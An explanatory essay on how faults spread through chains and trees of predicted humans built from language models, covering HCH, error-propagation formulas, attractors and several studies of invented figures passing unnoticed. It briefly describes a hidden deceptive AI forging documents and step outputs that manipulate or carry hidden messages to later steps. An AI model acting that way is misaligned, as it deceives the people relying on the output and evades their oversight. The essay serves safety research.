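# Contamination spreading through chains of language-model predictions

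## What a chain of predicted humans is and why anyone would build one

In a chain of predicted humans, a language model writes what a series of people would plausibly write, each working from what the previous person wrote. No real person takes part. The idea comes from AI safety researchers, who hoped to get serious intellectual work out of a powerful model while keeping the work recognisably human. However, one bad contribution near the start could spoil everything after it.

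### Predictors and conditioning

A language model is first trained to continue text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and repeatedly drawing from those probabilities produces a continuation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor that estimates what text would appear, using some model of how the world works and how events in the world end up as text in a training set. The paper compares the collection of training data to a camera, and the predictor estimates what the camera would show next.

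Conditioning means giving a predictor text or other observations, so that it predicts what would follow if they were real. The predictor can also use these observations to infer what happened earlier. If a document reports that somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably in the ground yesterday, and a good continuation will be consistent with that. An operator can condition on an observation, such as a newspaper article reporting that a bridge is sound, but not directly on the fact that the bridge is sound.

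A predictor outputs a likely next piece of text, which may be far from the best answer the model could produce. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The model wrote an article explaining that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what an article with that title would contain. They then added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, ARC being an alignment research group, and the model wrote a report announcing a full solution. The added words gave the model no new information about alignment, but they made a different document likely.

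A great deal depends on whose writing the operator asks for. Hubinger and colleagues want it to be a human's, because they think that what people write, even rather unusual people, is likely to be fairly safe. They don't think the same of AI systems, because a predictor asked for an AI's writing has to estimate what that AI would write, and the AI may have terrible aims. The predictor needn't be brilliant for this to be dangerous, since it would be unwise to take advice even from a human researcher who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

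Preferring humans limits the operator to tasks that some conceivable person or group of people could do. The preference is also hard to enforce, because very good work is increasingly a sign of a machine author. By 2022, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of a computer, though in 1990 it would have been evidence of exceptional players.

### From one predicted person to many

One predicted person with an afternoon won't solve a hard research problem, and the natural remedy is to use more of them. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that works on machine learning for deliberation, starts from what you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Suppose you can also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every copy can use 100 copies of its own, two layers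 give you up to 10,100 helpers, each working for no more than 15 minutes.

Factored cognition means solving a large problem through many small tasks, each done without knowledge of the whole problem. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is its limiting case. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on without end.

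Nobody can run an endless tree, so Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* defines a bounded version, f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n). Here x is the task, H is the person, and the second argument is a supply of further copies of H who share a limit of n calls. With no limit on n, the formula becomes HCH. Ought's example is 351 × 5019. Someone who can't do that in their head might ask one copy for 351 × 5000 and another for 351 × 19, then add the replies.

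A predictor can stand in for each person. The operator gives it a document containing the question, any answers colleagues have already sent, and the place where this person's reply begins. The predictor then estimates the reply. One such call, with its input and output, is a step. Steps form a chain when each one feeds the next, or a tree when one step combines the answers of several others, in which case the steps are the tree's nodes. Upstream steps supply a given step's input, and downstream steps use its output.

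Some early evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. In *factored cognition*, an experiment by the open research group EleutherAI, breaking arithmetic tasks into parts let the older model GPT-3 solve ones it otherwise could not. These were toy problems whose pieces fit together cleanly, unlike those of most research problems. Hubinger and colleagues expect the benefit to be general, because working in steps gives the model more computation and replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. But they say that trusting the reasoning requires believing that every step predicts a trustworthy reasoner. They also expect some loss of efficiency, since people divide problems in ways that suit people, and a model may have different strengths.

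### Many ordinary requests or one extraordinary one

Someone might build a chain of predicted humans instead of asking for the finished document because that document is so unlikely. If a complete solution to a famous open problem turned up next week, a sensible reader would wonder where it really came from, and a good predictor has to account for the same possibilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor assigns one chance in 10,000 to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI that can forge any document. If an operator asks for a routine report of a kind that human engineers would produce one time in 20 in the circumstances described, a human author is at least 500 times as likely as the forger. If the request is for a document that humans would produce only one time in a million, the forger becomes up to 100 times as likely as a human author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that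 the probability of such a forger stays roughly constant however strange the request. A request for a document that humans would produce with less than that probability should therefore be expected to return the forger's work. Short tasks also help because they leave less time in the predicted world for someone to build a dangerous AI.

This is a good argument for asking for ordinary things but an incomplete one for chains, because the same researchers warn against feeding one prediction's output into the next.

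A commenter on Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models* raised this choice. The post proposes describing a world in which humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years. The predictor then produces the textbook this civilisation writes in the year 4000. The commenter noted that researchers in such a world would want to run simulations of their own. If the researchers could use these simulations only for sub-questions, the result would be planet-scale HCH, so the commenter asked why not use the model to run HCH directly.

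Jermyn objected that a world able to run HCH probably hasn't restricted its computing hardware, and that somebody's unsafe AI takes over such worlds, so it would be better if the hardware didn't exist. The commenter was more afraid of how strange a world without it would be. The commenter argued that we can assume our present is safe, but a future that is very improbable given our present is more likely to have come from a different past, and some of those pasts contain a deceptive AI that fakes what the world looks like. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than humans having done something odd. For instance, a powerful religion that distrusts computers might ban simulations.

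Both worries seem reasonable, but they aren't quite about the same thing. Jermyn's worry applies to a predicted world that has HCH running inside it. An operator can also run the tree from outside, with each predicted person living in an ordinary present-day world where a colleague has sent some notes, and that world doesn't need to be able to run HCH. In that case the commenter's version looks better, as long as the notes look like they came from a colleague.

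### Six engineers and a dam

For example, the owner of an old dam might want to hold the water two metres higher. The operator sets up a chain of six predicted engineers. The first summarises the construction records and past inspections. The second assesses the rock under the dam, the third estimates the water pressure beneath it at the new level, and the fourth works out whether the dam could slide. The fifth considers floods and earthquakes, and the sixth recommends for or against. Each later engineer gets only a task and the previous engineer's report, so anything the fourth knows about the rock comes from the third's report.

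Contamination is a fault in one step's output that makes later steps faulty when they would otherwise have been sound. The last clause matters most, because plenty of things go wrong in a chain without being contamination:

- The second engineer gives the wrong year for the repainting of a gate. That is an error, but no later calculation uses it, and it stays where it is.
- The second engineer writes that the rock is "probably adequate" and that more tests would help. This is a weak answer. It leaves the third engineer with little to go on, but the gap is in plain view and a careful reader can allow for it.
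- The operator forgot to have anyone check the spillway, the channel that carries off flood water. All six reports can be correct and the recommendation still wrong. The fault lies in how the operator divided the problem, and a better second report would not repair it.

The test for contamination is to replace the second report with a sound one, keep everything else the same, and run the later steps again. If they come out right, the second report caused the errors. Since a predictor's output varies from run to run, a fair test requires running both versions many times and comparing how often the later steps fail.

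Four kinds of fault could enter at the second step. The report might contain an invented fact, such as a finding of solid rock from a drilling survey that never took place. The predictor might treat the report's author as an AI, and so estimate what an AI system would write about the rock instead of what an engineer would. The report might be manipulative, using flattery, urgency or slanted argument to push the next engineer towards approval. Or it might carry a hidden message, a pattern in the wording that a human reader would miss but that changes what the predictor writes at later steps. Because one predictor writes all six reports, the later engineers may share the second one's blind spots.

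### The models in the experiments are mostly not pure predictors

Most experiments on chains of language models use assistants, the kind of model behind a commercial chatbot. To make an assistant, developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further to answer as a helpful AI character. This further training is called post-training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a post-trained model is still largely a predictor. In their view, the base model can simulate a vast range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". They are unsure how complete this account is. Hubinger and colleagues are also uncertain, but they cite a mathematical result that supports it. The result applies when the developer rewards certain outputs and penalises the model for drifting from the base model.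 In the ideal limit, the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A predictor would update on evidence in the same way, with the reward in place of the evidence. Real training departs from this ideal, because tuned models often settle on one way of answering and drop others that would have received just as much reward.

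Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on some 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than post-trained ones in almost every direct comparison. The average gap for instruction-tuned models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model about the participant, such as their age, education and nationality, made almost no difference to predictions of individuals. This suggests that a line such as "you are a dam engineer aged 52" may not turn an assistant into a predictor of one. The evidence isn't decisive, because the study described people mostly by demographics and a chain needs a competent engineer more than a particular one.

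The gap also depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. The base models were more accurate in 213 comparisons and the post-trained models in 22. In one-shot games the post-trained models won by about four to one, and they also did better on simple lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. Post-trained models seem to predict decisions well when people behave in the textbook way, and badly once the players have a history with each other. *SimBench* (2025) similarly found that on survey-style questions, base models were more accurate where human answers varied widely, while instruction-tuned models got worse as disagreement grew.

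In the dam example, this suggests that an assistant may be a decent stand-in for an engineer doing a standard calculation. It is less clear that it can stand in for an engineer deciding whether to believe a colleague's odd report, and that decision determines whether a fault spreads down the chain.

Some findings from assistants should still apply to chains of predicted humans. A downstream step has only the text it is given, whoever the predictor is imitating. If the third engineer never sees the drilling records, a more human-like prediction won't reveal that the survey is missing. But how often a step repeats a false claim, questions it or quietly corrects it could differ a good deal between an assistant and a predicted engineer, so percentages measured on one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Experiments on assistants are least informative about the fault of predicting an AI author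 instead of a human one, because an assistant writes as an AI by design.

Training on human data can make a model a better stand-in for people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human experimental data, and it predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training set. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training on real replies from Reddit and StackExchange brought models closer to human responses than prompting did.

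## When one bad step spoils the final answer

The crudest way to estimate the risk in a chain is to assume that any one bad step spoils the final answer. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then all of them are sound with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the final answer is bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 2% per step, a chain of six steps gives a bad answer about 11% of the time, and a chain of twenty does so about 33% of the time.

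The same arithmetic appears in a well-known argument that language models can't write anything long, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a 1% chance of being wrong, a passage of 100 tokens is fully correct only 37% of the time. Real models do much better. They often correct themselves partway through, and the paper argues that only some tokens are critical and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text.

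*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a chain's error after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n if each step's error rate is at most ε given what came before. Independent, uncorrected errors reach this ceiling exactly. The formula works better as a ceiling than as a forecast because it assumes that every error is fatal and that nobody corrects any. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong date for the repainting of a gate, so ε should count only the faults that would spoil later work. As a rule of thumb, the number of steps a chain can have is the acceptable risk divided by the error rate per step. For example, an acceptable risk of 10% and an error rate of 2% per step allow about five steps.

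The ceiling no longer holds if old mistakes make new ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error stays in view and raises the failure rate of later steps, so that step t fails with probability roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the failure rate with a clean history and c measures the harm from earlier errors. With q = 2% and an invented value of c = 0.1, the twentieth step would fail about 12% of the time. The paper offers this model as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. The model suits steps that share one long document better than it suits the six engineers, who each see only the previous report.

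### What correction does to a chain

Let a be the chance that a step with sound input produces a contaminated output, and r the correction rate, which is the chance that a step with contaminated input produces a sound one. If p(t) is the chance of contamination after t steps, then

p(t + 1) = a(1 − p(t)) + (1 − r)p(t).

The first term covers sound reports that turn bad, and the second covers bad reports that stay bad. Starting from a sound input, the chance of contamination after n steps is

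a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)^n].

With r = 0 this becomes the Christmas-lights formula again. With any correction at all, the risk levels off at a/(a + r) instead of climbing to certainty. For a = 2%:

| Correction rate r | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 98% |
| 5% | 22% | 29% |
| 30% | 6% | 6% |

Even a modest correction rate of 30%, where a step given a bad report still passes the fault on 70% of the time, cuts the risk at twenty steps from a third to about one in sixteen. Adding more steps after that barely raises the risk, because later steps remove old faults about as fast as new ones appear.

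*Correction and Corruption* (2026) also measures these two rates: how often a model that revises an answer fixes a wrong one, and how often it breaks a right one. It reports that Liu and Meng (2026) independently put the equivalent rates into a two-state model of repeated revision. A model revising its own answer can still see the original question, but an engineer further down the chain may have no way to check what the second engineer wrote.

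Using a single correction rate, r, is a serious weakness because some faults are much harder to notice than others. The fourth engineer might notice an absurd water pressure, but could not tell from a well-written report that a drilling survey never took place. Suppose half of all new faults are obvious, with a correction rate of 60%, and the other half are invisible, with a rate of zero. The average is still 30%, but if each kind arises in 1% of steps, the risk after twenty steps is about 20%, not the 6% that a single rate would give. Nearly all of that risk comes from the invisible faults, which accumulate because they are never corrected.

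### Why trees are less forgiving

In a tree, a step takes in several answers at once, and any of them may be bad. Let b be the number of helpers each person consults, ε the chance of a fresh error, and s the pass-through rate, the chance that a bad answer from one helper spoils the result. The pass-through rate is one minus the correction rate. If f(k) is the chance that a step k levels above the bottom is contaminated, then

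f(k + 1) = ε + (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − s·f(k))^b].

Each helper's answer has probability s·f(k) of being both bad and damaging. The chance that none of the b answers does damage is (1 − s·f(k))^b, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does. The rest of the formula adds the chance that the person at this level makes their own mistake.

If each person has five helpers, and the fresh error rate and the error rate at the bottom are both 0.1%, the error rate six levels up differs greatly between pass-through rates of 0.1 and 0.5.

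| Level | Steps at this level | Contaminated, s = 0.1 | Contaminated, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom) | 15,625 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 3,125 | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 625 | 0.17% | 0.97% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.19% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.19% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20% | 15% |
| 6 (top) | 1 | 0.20% | 32% |

Both trees contain 19,531 steps, so a typical run has about 20 fresh errors. With s = 0.1, those errors almost never affect the final answer. With s = 0.5, they spoil it about a third of the time, and three more levels would raise that to about 93%.

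The dividing line is b·s = 1. While contamination is rare, the formula is approximately f(k + 1) = ε + b·s·f(k), so each level multiplies the existing contamination by b·s and adds about ε. If b·s is below 1, contamination settles near ε/(1 − b·s), which is 0.2% in the first case. If it is exactly 1, contamination rises by about ε per level. If it is above 1, contamination grows exponentially until most steps are bad.

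The share of bad steps grows at each level up the tree, much as a disease spreads, but each person reports to only one other, so a bad step can't spread to several people at once. The share grows because the total number of steps falls five-fold at each level, while the number of bad steps falls more slowly. With s = 0.5, there are about 16 bad steps at the bottom, 11 on the next level and 6 on the one after.

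A chain is a tree with b = 1, and since s can't exceed 1, a chain never crosses the line at b·s = 1. Applying intuitions from chains to trees is therefore risky. The 30% correction rate that kept contamination in the chain at 6% means s = 0.7, so with five helpers b·s is 3.5. The final answer is then contaminated about 89% of the time, even though fresh errors are twenty times rarer than in the chain. To keep the tree below the line, people with five helpers each must correct more than 80% of the bad answers they receive. In Ought's arrangement, with 100 helpers each, they would have to correct more than 99%.

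The true requirement could be looser or stricter. Some helpers' answers barely matter, which lowers s. If several helpers answer the same question, the person above can compare their answers. In Ought's multiplication example, however, a small error by either copy carries into the sum. The formula also assumes that helpers fail independently, which is doubtful when one predictor writes all their answers.

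### Texts that get themselves passed on

So far we have treated s and r as fixed numbers, but they depend on what the bad text contains, because people pass some things on much more readily than others. The posts collected on the *Humans consulting HCH* page of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, include a long discussion of this worry, centred on attractors. An attractor is a set of texts, small compared with all possible texts, such that a reader given one of them tends to write another from the same set.

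The blank page is an attractor if a person who receives nothing writes nothing. Very sad text might be one, if reading it makes people write sadly. An attractor can also be good, since careful notes may encourage the next person to be careful. In the chain formula, a bad attractor is contamination with a very low r. Once a chain enters one, it stays for about 1/r steps on average, which is roughly three steps at r = 30% and a hundred at r = 1%. Whether attractors matter therefore depends on the depth of the chain or tree, and on whether there are a few large attractors or a vast number of tiny ones.

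An attractor has to repair itself to last, because people don't copy exactly. A precise pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into reproducing it would be a poor attractor, since one wrong flash would probably break it. Gloom is much sturdier, because a reader who gets a slightly less gloomy note can supply the missing gloom from ordinary human habits. So we should expect attractors in HCH to look like exaggerated versions of normal human behaviour. Candidates include a way of framing the problem, a convincing argument that everyone should work on something else, an apparent solution that seems too important not to pass on, and a joke or conspiracy theory that people can't resist repeating.

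Most of these texts are fairly innocent, and nobody has to have designed them. But the texts that spread furthest do so because they suit human psychology, which is only loosely connected with being right. A person in HCH who knows they are stuck might ask for every argument that could change their mind. The good arguments will come back up the tree, but the arguments that are best at getting passed on will be overrepresented.

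In HCH, questions travel down the tree and answers travel back up. The first question a person asks, before any reply arrives, depends only on the question they received, so the first questions form a simple chain. This chain could continue forever. For example, a person asked about malaria vaccines might ask a copy about antimalarial drugs, who might ask another copy about vaccines, and so on. A workable HCH therefore needs a rule that makes people eventually stop asking. Even with such a rule, sadness could spread all the way down the chain before the questions stop.

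Answers are harder to capture because someone combining five replies is also answering their own question, and almost certainly no small set of replies would pull them in whatever that question was. The discussion therefore uses a weaker idea, the probable attractor, which is a set that usually reproduces itself given typical questions and other replies. The product b·s applies here again, since each reply influences its reader less than a question would, but several replies arrive at once.

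One commenter proved a little more by treating HCH as a lookup table from messages to replies. If messages have a maximum length and the person always reacts to the same input in the same way, only finitely many such tables exist. Adding a level to the tree turns one table into another, so the sequence of tables must eventually enter a cycle. Reaching the cycle may take a very long time, and the proof doesn't show whether the answers in it are any good.

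### Doesn't ordinary research have the same problem?

Human researchers also read each other's notes, catch each other's moods and get stuck in fashionable framings. A commenter used this to argue for imitating people. If an imitation of us would end up in some strange attractor, we would too, so if we could plausibly solve the alignment problem, a reliable enough imitation should also solve it, given more time.

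The reply was that HCH differs from a research community in ways that should make attractors larger, longer-lived and weirder. Every reader in HCH is the same person, so a bad idea that persuades one copy persuades them all, whereas in an ordinary field it eventually reaches someone who isn't persuaded. Each copy also gets only what the last one wrote down, while a researcher who returns to a problem the next day still has all their memories and half-formed doubts. Finally, each copy has to produce something that counts as an answer.

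The commenter didn't accept that last difference, since one can ask a copy for its most useful thoughts so far. For the other differences, the commenter suggested longer working periods and a group of people instead of one person. The group could perhaps be a whole forum, but not the entire world, because a hostile AI might then appear in the predicted text.

The reply seems right about HCH as usually described, but the monoculture is partly a choice, since an operator with a predictor can just as easily ask for a different engineer at every step. It is much less clear whether six names produce six different ways of thinking when one model predicts them all. Another participant thought attractors were the smaller worry, because HCH is basically a giant bureaucracy, and people are bad at those even when nobody in them is spreading bad ideas.

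### What happens when readers pass text along

In iterated learning, each learner learns only from what the previous one produced, then produces something for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that a chain of identical learners who update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, converges to their prior, meaning what they believed before seeing any evidence. Human participants behaved much the same way when they had to learn and pass on a relationship between two quantities. Whatever the relationship at the start, within one to four rounds they converged on one in which both quantities increase together.

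*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises the prediction as drift towards what the learners expect and away from the evidence. In the dam example, the sixth engineer might end up describing a typical dam. That report could be sensible and well written, with no identifiable invented facts, but omit the unusual crack in this dam's foundations because an engineer had left it out several reports earlier.

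Language models aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so it helps to test how they behave. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 human-written texts. Each model was asked to rephrase a text, continue it or write a new text inspired by it, then pass the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 steps. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and starting text five times and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

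One study estimated attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the final length after 50 steps is 300 characters plus 0.4 times the starting length. A text of 1,000 characters would end at 700, and another 50 steps would bring it to 580. With further repetition, the length approaches 300/(1 − 0.4) = 500 characters, which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is one minus the slope, or 0.6 here. A strength of 1 would mean that the starting length has no effect on the final length.

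Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to almost nothing, so a chain can clean text as well as spoil it. Results after a single step predicted long-run results poorly. Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

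The pull toward attractors was strongest when models continued a document. Of the tasks tested, this is the most like a chain of predicted humans, since continuing a document is what a pure predictor does. Attractors also appeared in the base models in the study, so the further training that makes an assistant can't be the whole cause, though it did move some attractors and change their strength.

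How a model picks its words strongly affects whether the wording settles down. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase the same sentences for 15 rounds and found that they soon began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, Llama3-70B scored 0.60 in English, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The larger Qwen2.5-72B showed a particularly strong cycle in both English and Chinese. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, switched between four models or raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

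Wang and colleagues also tested self-repair almost directly, by altering 5% of the text after every round and letting the model continue. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. So the cycle absorbed the synonym changes easily but the word swaps only in part.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. When a model always chose the likeliest word, chains fell into short loops. One model alternated forever between two wordings, "beginning with a prologue" and "starting with a prologue". But when GPT-4o-mini sampled its words at random, with likelier words chosen more often, between 66% and 76% of chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds.

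The two studies conflict less than they seem to. At each round, Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates, which pushes a chain towards repetition. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single character differed, so a chain could produce new sentences indefinitely without changing its meaning. Each of their sampled chains also kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. For contamination, whether the facts survive matters much more than the wording.

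Later steps in a chain mostly don't correct earlier errors. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They split each result into small claims and checked those against the original. With Llama-3.1-8B and news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with two models sharing the work, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

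One story began with a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, a bus had received the fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation for being hit by a rock, and by the hundredth, a small car was receiving compensation after an explosion. This is close to the r = 0 case in the chain formula. Once the lorry has become a bus, the text contains no trace of the lorry, so even a perfect translator would pass the bus on. The practical remedy was to lower a. At almost zero temperature, accuracy through French fell a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped.

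In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains of 100 steps in which each copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on to the next the important parts of what it had received. They started each chain with a 195-word news story about library renovations and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages disappeared almost as fast.

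Dropping a hedge can contaminate the chain of reports on the dam even if nobody invents anything. If one engineer writes that the rock is "probably adequate" and the next report leaves out "probably", a weak but honest answer becomes an overconfident one.

A chain can also change how assertive a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they all scored around 4.4. A chain that treated engineering reports this way would make a guess about the rock sound more certain and a clear warning sound less certain, so the last engineer could no longer tell them apart by tone.

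The same study offers some evidence about the very sad text attractor, or at least about strong emotion in general. Social media posts written with overwhelming emotion fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale, and even calm posts became calmer. But an assistant like Gemini seems to damp emotion, whereas a person might amplify it, so this is only weak evidence that a chain of predicted humans would avoid the attractor.

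In all of these experiments, models rewrite or extend a text, whereas each engineer at the dam has a new job to do. The experiments are therefore more like HCH's first questions being passed down than its answers being passed up. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* similarly criticizes earlier chain studies, including the one by Perez and colleagues, for not measuring against known rules whether the knowledge needed for a task survives. A new task could raise the correction rate, because calculating with a false number sometimes shows that it's false. It could also make models leave out more details that seem irrelevant at the time.

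A person reading the final output may not notice the damage. When Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people texts that had been through 100 steps, the readers remembered fewer of the facts but found the texts more polished and credible than the originals.

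## Invented facts passed on as findings

Suppose the second engineer at the dam writes that tests on rock cores from fourteen boreholes gave a friction coefficient of 0.8 between the dam and the rock. Nobody drilled those boreholes, and the true coefficient is 0.6. The predictor wrote the sentence because reports like this usually contain something similar, and 0.8 is an ordinary value.

The third engineer, who is estimating the water pressure, repeats the figure as background. The claim now looks like something two engineers have accepted, although the third had no way to check it. The fourth engineer puts the number to use. After allowing for the upward push of the water beneath it, the dam presses down with 1,500 tonnes per metre of its length, and the reservoir pushes it sideways with 800 tonnes. The safety factor against sliding is therefore

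0.8 × 1,500 / 800 = 1.5.

With the true coefficient, it would be about 1.1. The fifth engineer notes a 50% margin against sliding and moves on to floods and earthquakes. The sixth recommends raising the water level and adds that sliding is not a concern.

Everyone after the second engineer did competent work, so nothing in the later reports looks odd. But each rewrite removed something a checker would need. A checker with the second report and the owner's records could look for the borehole survey and find that it doesn't exist. Someone with the fifth report would need the formula, the weight and the water force to get from the 50% margin back to 0.8, and would have no particular reason to try. The sixth report contains no numbers, so checking its claim about sliding means redoing the sliding analysis, which is the work the operator built the chain to do.

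In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. This let a person check a high-level summary against the summaries beneath it without reading the book. But if a low-level summary contains an invented event, a faithful summary of it will contain the event too, and a person comparing the two will find nothing wrong.

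### How errors become harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain much like the one at the dam, with GPT-4o-mini in all four roles. The researcher extracted figures from company filings, the analyst computed growth rates and ratios, the writer turned these into a short report, and the reviewer checked it for internal consistency. Each role after the first received only the previous one's text. They tested the chain on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of expert-written questions about company filings with known answers.

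After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two checkers then examined the text at every stage. One was GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, so it had to judge by what seemed suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

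| Text examined | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns raw figures into growth rates and ratios. The reviewer's step changes little because the reviewer mostly edits.

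Singh and Pawar's results don't quite support their conclusion that nearly a quarter of the errors survive undetected in the final report. If both checkers miss an altered figure, the chain may have absorbed it into a conclusion, as at the dam, or the writer may have left it out of a 400-word report, which could be harmless. Searching the final text for the altered number can't distinguish these cases either. The sixth engineer's report would count as clean by that test, because 0.8 no longer appears in it.

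A better checker catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave other models the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see. Llama 3 70B found 51% of them, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested, found 87%. Every model did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because adding several points to a percentage often makes it absurd, while a large company's costs could easily be a fifth higher than they are. A friction coefficient of 0.8 is also plausible, so it is hard to catch.

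In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar varied when checks took place. They ran the chain again with Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted how many of the altered figures remained in the final report. With no checks, 60.7% remained. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and a check after every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. They take this to mean that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

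The dam example gives good reason to believe early checks are better, but this experiment is a weak test of late ones. The check at the end could only flag an error, and nobody was left to correct it, so it could not lower survival. The 2.3-point difference is probably variation between runs. The checks also compared figures with a list of correct values, which nobody at the dam has.

They also report that 89.3% of errors escaped the last of the three checks between steps. This figure makes late checks look worse than they were because it counts all 346 planted errors, though only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. The last check caught 10.7% of the original errors, or about 43% of those still there. By the same measure, the first check caught 78% and the second 74%. Prose does seem to hide errors from a number-matching program, but far from all of them.

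Catching an error didn't always fix it. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the next step didn't use the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. As a result, chains with checks between steps scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 for chains with a check only at the end. But the scorer judged internal consistency without seeing the filings, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score very well.

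### What a later step can repair

A step can repair a fault only if it has another way to reach the right answer. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *OrchestraBench* with chains of arithmetic tasks in which each stage uses the previous stage's result. They planted one fault at the first stage of chains with three to seven stages and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through them 750 times. The fault was a broken tool, an ambiguous instruction, misleading material in the context, conflicting results from other agents, or a premature action. The table gives the average number of later stages that each type of fault spoiled.

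| Stages in the chain | Broken tool | Ambiguous instruction | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

The last column rises by exactly one per stage, so these faults made every later stage wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly guarantees this, since a stage that must use a wrong number will get a wrong result. The broken tool, however, did no damage, because the model still had the numbers and could do the sum without it.

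They then tested whether access to the right information explains the difference. When they gave the model a trusted copy of the earlier value and permission to correct mistakes, it recovered from 67% of the faults that otherwise tend to spread. With permission but no trusted value, it recovered from 8%. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still in the input.

The correction rate also varied with the wording of the task, even for a single model and a single type of fault. When Chen and colleagues presented the same arithmetic as a loan application passing through four staff members, recovery from the broken tool fell from 100% to 70%, while recovery from the ambiguous instruction rose from 30% to 40%.

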